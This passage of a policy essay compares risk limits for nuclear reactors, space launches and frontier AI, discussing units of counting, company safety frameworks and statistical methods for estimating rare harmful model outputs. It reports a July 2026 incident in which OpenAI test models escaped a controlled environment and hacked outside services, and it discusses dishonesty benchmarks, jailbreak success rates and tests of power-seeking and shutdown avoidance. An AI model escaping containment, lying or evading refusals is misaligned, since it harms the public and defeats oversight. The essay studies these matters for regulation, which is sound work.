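However, the definition covers the facility that a Part 53 licence application is for, so it seems to exclude an older reactor next door that was licensed under the previous rules. Fleming expected most new reactors to be built on existing sites and asked how to combine the risks of old and new ones, but the definition includes no method for doing so. The definition also seems to let a developer apply for two four-module plants on neighbouring plots and receive two allowances instead of one, unless the NRC's guidance prevents this.

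The rule gives no figure for acceptable risk. An NRC proposal included the health goals among its performance standards, but the final text did not make them a requirement. In its *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, criticises the omission. It expects most applicants to fall back on the established benchmarks, which would create "an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one". In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide on acceptable metrics and objectives, *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), and took comments until 21 September.

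Part 53 also shows a limit of the health goals. A goal about the average nearby resident is equally strict whether a thousand people or a million live near the plant, although the expected number of deaths is a thousand times higher in the second case. According to *Part 53*, the NRC's overview of the rules, developers may now propose sites in densely populated centres if they assess the risks to society against the benefits. That assessment has to account for the number of people at risk, because the individual goal does not.

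### From one reactor to the whole fleet

Carefully defining what counts as part of a plant does not limit the number of plants. The world has about 440 power reactors. If each has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of accidents is 0.044 a year, or one in about 23 years. With 4,000 reactors at the same frequency, it is 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years.

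| Reactors, each at 1 in 10,000 per year | Average time between accidents | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 0.1% |
| 440 | 23 years | 36% |
| 4,000 | 2.5 years | 98% |

The last column assumes that accidents at different reactors are independent. Every reactor in the table meets the benchmark. For a fleet of 4,000 to average one accident every 23 years, each reactor would have to be nine times safer, with an accident probability of about 1.1 in 100,000 per year.

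If small reactors with a tenth of the output replaced today's fleet, it would take 4,400 of them to produce the same amount of electricity. A per-reactor limit would then allow ten times as many accidents, each involving about a tenth as much fuel. The public probably wouldn't consider that an even trade, since each accident would probably bring its own evacuation and loss of confidence in the technology. A limit per unit of electricity would keep the allowed number of accidents the same, much as counting deaths per ton of coal left out how many miners did the work.

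The historical record is a rough check on the benchmark, but it raises the same question of what to count. Three accidents have caused severe core damage at large power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which gives one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting damaged cores instead gives one per 4,000 reactor-years.

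At the benchmark rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce two accidents on average. Three or more would happen about a third of the time, so three accidents are no evidence against the benchmark. Five or more would happen only about 5% of the time, so counting the five damaged cores instead makes it look as if the industry missed the benchmark. But that calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when a single tsunami caused them all. A report needs both counts, accidents for the statistical test and damaged cores for measuring the harm.

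Three events are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. The count leaves out several smaller accidents in which fuel melted, and including them would raise the rate. It also mixes very different designs. Chernobyl's reactor type never operated in the United States, and operators everywhere changed equipment and training after each accident, so the past average may overstate the risk of today's reactors. The benchmark is also a goal only for new American designs. The record supports the claim that the worldwide rate has been within a few times 1 in 10,000, but it can't show that the rate is now much lower.

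The AI equivalent of a reactor has no physical boundary. Even though a regulator can see where one nuclear plant ends, the NRC's staff and its advisers disagreed about what the limit covered. Anyone who sets a limit "per model" has to specify whether it includes later versions and copies adapted by customers, and whether a safeguard shared by several products counts once or several times. They also have to specify which hazards the estimate covers, as Wolf Creek's fires show.

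AI deployments can also grow faster than a reactor fleet. A reactor takes years to build and needs a licence, so a government would know about 4,000 reactors long before they started up. An AI company can start thousands of extra copies of a model in a day, and rival companies can release models without anyone adding up their combined risk. The total risk could therefore rise even if every copy or model stayed within its own limit.

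## Limits per model and per deployment

Most existing rules for frontier AI use the model, or its release, as their unit. They give the developer duties, such as testing a model, writing a report or adding safeguards, but none sets a risk limit, meaning a probability of catastrophe that the developer must stay below. The triggers for those duties still matter because a regulator who added a risk limit to these rules would probably keep the triggers.

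### What triggers the existing rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

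The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" if it might plausibly reach a threshold and no earlier safeguards report covers its risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release and major agents it uses only internally. They also include significant changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further) or publishing its weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy).

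Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. When it introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it reviews a safety case before the external launch of any model that has reached a relevant level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as organised reasoning and evidence meant to show that a particular way of deploying a system is safe enough.

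Legislators have chosen similar triggers. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report on a model's risks when it places the model on the European market. California's SB 53 requires a report when a developer gives third parties access to a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely.

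| Rule | Main trigger | What it covers before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | New or updated deployment that may reach a threshold | Major internal agents, and development of models at Critical |
| Google DeepMind's framework | External launch of a model at a critical capability level | Large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Placing a model on the EU market | Lighter evaluations during development |
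| California's SB 53 (New York's act is similar) | Giving third parties a new or substantially modified model | Summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months |

The last column varies a good deal, and the exceptions can be narrow. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic, which now publishes Risk Reports periodically, ties its assessments less closely to releases.

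None of these rules includes a number for the risk it would tolerate, which it would need to be a risk limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI scored 10% on that criterion for defining severe harm, but it was unclear what probability of severe harm the company would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals.

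The review scored what companies had published, and a company may apply a stricter standard in private. Some of the frameworks have also changed since. But a missing probability has practical consequences. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a deployment. If ten deployments pass that test, nobody can add up the risk that the company has accepted, because the test gives no figures. Vague commitments are also harder to violate than numerical ones. This matters because, as Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

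### Why a limit per model makes sense

A limit is useful only if it can change a decision, and the important decisions are about models. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it, but nobody makes a comparable decision about a single query.

The evidence also comes model by model. OpenAI's testers try to draw out everything a particular model can do, using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. A limit per query would need the same evidence plus an estimate of how people will use the model.

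Some hazards also arise about once per model, however much people use it. A thief needs to copy the weights only once. A developer can publish the weights, or give the public a dangerous ability for the first time, only once. If a is the expected number of catastrophes from hazards of this kind, b is the rate per query and n is the number of queries, then

expected catastrophes per model = a + bn

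Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance over a model's life that someone steals its weights and uses them to cause a catastrophe, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe per query:

| Queries over the model's life | From theft | From queries | Theft's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |

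A limit per query would handle theft badly. The theft risk per query falls by a factor of 10,000 between the first row and the last, although the weights are no better protected. Averaging an aircraft's take-off risk over a longer flight has the same effect. A limit per model counts the theft risk once, however many queries the model answers.

"Once per model" is only roughly right for theft, though, because the probability of theft grows the longer the weights sit on a server. If it is 1 in 100,000 per month, it reaches 1 in 10,000 after ten months and 6 in 10,000 after five years. It also depends on how many servers hold the weights and how many people have access, and both numbers tend to rise with use.

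Once one company has released a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, a second company's release of an equally capable model adds less risk. OpenAI's framework allows for this. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

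Stelling and colleagues criticise clauses of this kind for tying safety standards to what competitors do. A numerical limit on added risk would have a similar weakness. If ten developers each add 1 in 1,000 to the risk of catastrophe, each meets a limit of 1 in 500, but together they add 1 in 100. A regulator who lets developers count only the risk they add therefore needs a separate limit on the total.

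### What counts as a new model

A limit per model caps the total risk from everything anyone does with one model, but the total risk it allows across the industry grows with the number of models. If the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per model, a company that releases five models a year could cause an average of one catastrophe every 200 years. If twelve companies each release ten models a year, the average could be one about every eight years. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models "more often than ever", because advances in reasoning brought new abilities with less training than before.

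The number of risk allowances a developer gets depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, gives it web access in March, lets customers fine-tune it in May and replaces it with a slightly better version in July. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 per model, the developer gets one allowance if these are all one model and four if each is new. Both readings are defensible. The weights may be identical in January and March, but a model that can act on the web is more dangerous than one that can only chat. The weights alone don't determine the risk, because a frontier system's abilities also depend on context, prompting, the tools it can use and the other systems it interacts with (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

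OpenAI treats a change in deployment conditions as significant when it makes the existing reports on the model's abilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Smaller models that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. This is a sensible way to decide when to test again, but it would work poorly for allocating risk allowances because the developer would receive another allowance with every significant change.

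The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act take the opposite approach. Under them, a model begins with a large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training), and whatever the same developer builds from it afterwards counts as the same model. This prevents a developer from getting a new allowance with each update. But it would be a poor way to decide when to test, because a model can change a great deal between pre-training and its tenth update.

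A limit needs both definitions, for different purposes:

- A model version is a set of weights together with the safeguards, tools and access conditions that its safety evidence covers. A new version begins when a change makes that evidence no longer apply, and the developer must then estimate the risk again.
- A model family is every version that a developer derives from one pre-training run, including smaller models that it trains to imitate the larger one. The whole family shares one allowance.

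In the example, the developer would have to produce up to four estimates and keep their sum within 1 in 1,000. The sum may overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because versions of one model tend to share flaws. If one hidden flaw accounts for all the risk in all four versions, the true chance could be as low as the largest single estimate. The sum is still a safe upper bound, and a developer who wants to claim a lower total because the risks overlap could be asked to prove the overlap.

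A family isn't a perfect unit either. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning (training by reward) after pre-training, so models in one family can differ greatly in ability. A developer that has used up its allowance also has a reason to start another pre-training run. The expense limits this abuse, but companies regularly start new runs anyway.

### Splitting a release to fit the limit

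Deployments are even easier to multiply than models. A company might offer a model to selected testers, then to subscribers, then to software developers, and then through another company's cloud service. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 per deployment, it could count these as four deployments and accept a total risk of 4 in 10,000. The American rules for new reactors may similarly allow a developer to accept more total risk by splitting one site into two plants.

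A company can also get around a limit per model by splitting its queries across several models. If each query carries a one-in-a-trillion risk, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows a billion queries over a model's life, ignoring other hazards. A company that expects ten billion queries is supposed to make each query ten times safer. If the limit treats separately trained models as separate units, the company could instead release ten nearly identical models and send a tenth of its customers to each. Each model would comply, but together they would expose the public to ten times the intended risk.

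California's law contains a partial defence against splitting, though it measures training computation rather than exposure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. A risk limit could similarly add up all deployments of a model family, whatever the company calls them.

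Adding up risks across deployments also makes it harder to overlook shared safeguards. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse many existing ones. This saves work, but a single way to defeat a shared filter could then affect every product that relies on it. If four separate reviews each found the filter adequate, they would count as four favorable findings even though all four concern the same filter.

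### Whether risk ends when a model is withdrawn

A limit over a model's life has to specify when that life ends. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, withdrawing it stops new queries, but someone can still steal the weights until the developer deletes every copy. People also keep whatever the model helped them make. If someone uses a model to design a weapon in 2027 and releases it in 2030, the harm counts toward the model's total even if the developer withdrew the model in 2028.

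Published weights have no withdrawal date, because people who already have copies can keep using and modifying them after the developer stops offering the download.

The estimate of risk also goes out of date. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, because the tools and techniques around it keep improving. A model that was within its limit at release may therefore exceed it two years later without any change to its weights. Companies account for this in their procedures, though not in numerical terms. Google DeepMind (2025) committed in February of that year to review a model's safety case after deployment as well as before. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing nonprofit METR, describes evaluations after deployment as typical of these policies.

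A workable rule would cover any harm from the model until the developer has deleted every copy it controls. For published weights, the regulator would have to choose an arbitrary fixed period, such as ten years, because nobody could estimate harm over an unlimited period.

### Exposure before release

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By OpenAI's account, this happened while the company was testing the models internally on a benchmark, not through misuse of a product. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, and OpenAI had weakened their refusals of hacking requests for the test.

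The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows a problem with any limit that starts counting at release, because the models involved were in a form that OpenAI was using for testing. A limit per external deployment would not have covered it. A limit per model would have covered it only if counting began before release, and the regulator would still have had to decide which model to count it against, because at least two were involved.

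The July incident may also have been one of many. California has sued OpenAI over it, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called it one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That is an allegation, and the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. But if the count is even roughly right, the hazard recurs as a company trains and tests its models, unlike the publication of weights, which happens once.

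OpenAI itself concluded that release is too late a starting point. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, but now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment.

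In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

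This makes the training run a unit of approval, which fills much of the gap before release. But OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A training run is also no easier to define than a model, because developers stop runs, restart them from saved copies and branch them. Many runs never lead to a product. If each run had its own allowance, a company that trained more would be allowed more risk, even if it released nothing.

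It would be better to give the model family one allowance and divide it among the stages of its life. A limit of 1 in 1,000 might allot 3 in 10,000 to training and testing, 2 in 10,000 to internal use and 5 in 10,000 to everything after release. The division would be somewhat arbitrary, like the assumption of one hundred failure conditions behind aviation's one in a billion. Its purpose would be to hold reviewers of a training run to a limit consistent with the one used at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, already describes separate safeguards for the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment.

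Some recent proposals move the trigger earlier still. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they build systems beyond agreed levels of ability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This trigger could catch a dangerous model earlier than a review at release would, but it is a capability threshold rather than a model or a release, and it doesn't specify a probability of harm. Other proposals keep the release as the unit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that companies share models for review up to 30 days before release, as Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports. That review would come after most of the training and testing.

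### Launches and re-entries: a limit per event

Spaceflight is the closest precedent for a numerical limit per release, because a company plans each launch and a government approves it. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, limits the risk to the public to 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) per launch. Each re-entry has a separate allowance of the same size, so a capsule that launches and returns has two. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses communications satellites, uses the same figure for the risk from each satellite that falls to Earth at the end of its life.

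The FAA limits the expected number of casualties, which is a different unit of harm from the one in most proposals for AI. Under this limit, an accident that could hurt a thousand people must be a thousand times less likely than one that could hurt a single person. Applied to the release of an AI model, the same limit would allow at most a 1-in-10-million chance of an event with a thousand casualties.

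None of these limits becomes stricter as the number of launches and satellites grows. In a 2023 report to Congress, the FAA estimated that about 28,000 hazardous fragments a year would reach the ground by 2035 if the large constellations planned for low orbits grew as expected and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. The expected number of casualties would be 0.6 a year, or about one every 20 months.

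A fleet can produce a total of that size even if every satellite complies. Suppose an operator has 30,000 satellites, each of which lasts five years, so that 6,000 re-enter every year. If each is exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties is

6,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.6 per year

SpaceX objected strongly to the FAA's rate, but not to the addition. It told the agency that Starlink satellites burn up completely and that the estimate relied on a study, more than twenty years old, of another company's satellite. It added that 325 Starlink satellites had re-entered since 2020 without anyone finding debris.

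The complaint about the old study is fair, because satellites that burn up completely add nothing to the total, however many re-enter. The 325 re-entries are weaker evidence. Even with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, they would have caused only 0.03 casualties on average, so the absence of casualties is almost no evidence that the risk is lower. The lack of recovered debris is slightly better evidence, but most fragments would fall into the sea or onto empty land, where nobody would find them.

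With thousands of units, a small error in the estimated risk of each one becomes a large error in the total. An AI developer releases far fewer models than SpaceX launches satellites, so the error is multiplied less. But the risk estimate for each model is much less certain, and developers can't measure that risk by letting models cause catastrophes, just as SpaceX can't measure its risk by counting casualties from 325 re-entries.

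Under the US government's guidelines for its own space missions, revised in 2019, operators of large constellations should limit the combined casualty risk from all their re-entering satellites. This partly addresses total risk because the limit applies to the whole constellation, much like one allowance for a whole model family. But it doesn't restrict the number of constellations, so five operators could each stay within the limit and together impose five times as much risk on the people below.

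## Limits per query

A limit per query would be AI's closest equivalent to aviation's limit per flight hour. Under either limit, the total risk allowed grows with use. None of the laws and company frameworks in the previous section contains a limit per query. But developers do measure how often their models respond badly to test prompts, and xAI used to set a maximum for two of these rates.

### The thresholds that xAI set

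xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closer than other developers to a measurable standard. In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" on an internal test of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie.

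A MASK test records what the model says when it has an incentive to lie, asks for its belief in a neutral setting, and compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 49% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it responds. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the result was too close to the limit to show that the model's true rate was below it.

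The limits were also open to interpretation. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether the 1-in-20 rate applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The filter that screens requests to Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology prompts, but 20% when testers added text meant to trick it. The first figure is below the 1-in-20 rate and the second is four times the 1-in-20 rate, though the model itself may still refuse requests that the filter misses.

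xAI also made an exception for a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. It wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The critic in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the limit had no exception for particular uses, which is a fair reading of the text.

xAI (2026) dropped the thresholds from its current framework, which took effect on 30 June. It now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk and compare them with acceptance criteria, but it publishes no figure for either. This could be better than the old approach, because a risk limit needs a probability of harm. But outsiders can't check a model against an unpublished number, as they could against the old threshold of 1 in 20. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) stated that the new model was below the framework's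 safety thresholds for knowledge that could help make weapons, but it didn't give the thresholds.

### From a bad answer to a catastrophe

Even when xAI's limits were in force, neither threshold had a stated connection to the kind of catastrophe described in its 2025 framework. The framework quotes California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that an earlier version of xAI's thresholds was not tied to any specific threat scenario or safeguard.

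Getting from the answer rate to a probability of catastrophe per query takes at least two more numbers:

probability of catastrophe per query = share of queries that are dangerous × share of those that the model answers × chance that an answer leads to a catastrophe

Suppose one query in a million seeks help with a biological weapon, the model answers 1 in 20 of these, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe. The risk is then 5 in 10 trillion per query, or a 1-in-2,000 chance per year at a billion queries a year. xAI's limit covered only the share of these queries that the model answers. If the other two numbers could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate could range from 5 in a quadrillion to 5 in 100 billion, a 10,000-fold difference.

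The chance that an answer leads to a catastrophe is the hardest of the three to estimate. It depends on the user's skill, money and access to a laboratory, and on what the user could have learned elsewhere. For dishonesty, it is hard even to describe how an answer would lead to a catastrophe, since most lies told under test conditions would harm nobody.

A measured rate also depends on how the developer runs the test. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had evaluated earlier models only on the English prompts in its multilingual refusal test, so the old and new results were not comparable. Its published MASK results have a similar problem:

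| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK, regraded | 1.9% |

The figure for the third model comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). For Grok 4.6, xAI stopped counting a response as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This correction seems reasonable, but it means nobody can tell from these figures how much more honest the models became. A regulator who writes a rate into a limit should therefore also specify the test and the grading, and recalculate old results whenever either changes.

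### Why an average misleads

A single rate per query also doesn't show how risk varies between queries. Suppose two models each receive the same 10,000 different queries. Model A has a 1-in-10,000 chance of answering each query harmfully, while model B always answers one particular query harmfully and never the others. The average rate is the same, and a test that asked 1,000 randomly chosen queries once each would have about a 10% chance of finding a problem in either model.

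But the two models pose very different dangers. Someone who discovers model B's bad query can get the harmful answer every time, while an attacker using model A would have to ask about 10,000 times on average. Model B is also easier to fix, because its developer only has to block one query.

Real models are somewhere in between, and the risk varies enormously from query to query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to demean someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was 5 in a trillion. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times higher. The lower estimate is too small for anyone to have checked it by direct sampling, but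 even if it is a thousand times too low, the two estimates still differ by a factor of 300,000.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

If a few queries carry most of the risk, a small test will probably miss them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk from queries that the test did not include. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

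The starting point is the elicitation probability of a query, the probability that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and give a harmful answer the thousandth time. A test that records one response per query will probably record only a refusal. Measuring the elicitation probability shows how likely the harmful answer is.

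The next step is to look at how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Let p(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. For 1,000 queries, p(n) is roughly the elicitation probability of the most dangerous one. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it tends to follow

−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and this formula comes from one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

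To make a forecast, they took the ten most dangerous queries in a test, fitted the constants to them, and extended the line to a larger number of queries. Suppose p(n) is 1 in 100 million for 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The exponent has gone from −8 to −4, and the formula implies that it halves again with every tenfold increase:

| Queries | Elicitation probability that one query in this many reaches |
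|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but a million queries of the same kind would probably produce several.

The method can forecast the worst single query, the share of queries above a chosen danger level, or the probability of at least one harmful response when the model answers every query once. Jones and colleagues calculate this probability with the formula for at least one event, using each query's own probability instead of the average.

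The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. Measuring the probability of every possible harmful answer would have taken too much computation, so most experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, or of a key word in it. Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries were then compared with results for 10,000 to 90,000, using four versions of Claude.

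The typical errors were large, although much smaller than those of a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution:

| Forecast of harmful instructions | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |
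| Share of queries above a danger level, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |

Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests. When 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method underestimated the worst query's risk, which is the less safe error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

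A smaller experiment measured something closer to the harm a regulator would care about. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the instructions in them contained the key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues also looked at misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what the developer or user wants. They gave a model 100,000 different background instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real access to a computer, as the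 researchers acknowledge.

The largest extrapolation in forecasting the worst query was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation and the forecasts rest on ten data points. The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their approach after each refusal, or users who find new uses for a model.

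### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind need the elicitation probability of each test query, but measuring a small probability by repeating the query is slow. For some queries, a model gives a harmful answer only after 10,000 attempts or more. Angell and colleagues have a faster method.

They first demonstrated that refusals are less reliable than they look. They put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models with published weights. They recorded the response that each model built by choosing the likeliest word at every step, and then 10,000 random responses to each request:

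| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can change which model appears safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the first column, but Llama gives harmful responses to more requests with many samples.

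Their faster method is importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activity while it runs to make harmful responses more likely, draw responses from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. The correction multiplies each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it, divided by how likely the unsafe version was. If half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original model, the estimate for the original is

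1/2 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 10,000

The unsafe version must be similar enough to the original to make the same kinds of mistakes. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the two models, or let the unsafe one start a response and the original finish it, and used a search procedure to choose the mixture with the least error. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

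They then combined their estimates with extreme value theory. They reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, and from 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries they accurately predicted how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of danger. This usefully complements the work of Jones and colleagues, who had to rely on the probability of a particular sentence.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it through an ordinary customer account. Another AI model judges which responses are harmful, and it makes mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions on small models that do not reason before responding. They also could not check estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because the ordinary samples used for comparison would contain no harmful responses.

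### Measuring real traffic

Test queries may differ from what people ask, so OpenAI estimates rates from its own traffic, using a method described in *Deployment Simulation*. Before a release, researchers take recent conversations with an older model, delete the last response, and have the new model write a replacement. They count the undesirable responses to get a forecast, then check it against real traffic after the release.

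OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* is one of the few sources of per-query rates for deployed models. It gives rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 turns of conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and that it worked. An advantage of the method is that the model receives an ordinary user request, with nothing to suggest a test.

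OpenAI used about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat to test five of its models for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and safety problems. It compared the results with rates in its own traffic, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. Other researchers could run the public version without access to private conversations, which would help a regulator who doesn't want to rely on a company's own figures.

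These are good measurements of fairly common problems. But even if 1.3 million conversations contained no examples of a failure, its true rate could still be about 1 in 430,000, more than 2,000 times one in a billion. Ordinary traffic also contains few skilled attackers, and most of the misbehaviour that OpenAI counts is far from catastrophic.

### How many queries a test would need

The figure of 1 in 430,000 comes from a rule of thumb for tests that find no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough independent trials to bring (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no failure, down to 5%:

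n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

OpenAI's figures fit the rule: in 100,000 samples, a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. The required numbers grow quickly:

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 |
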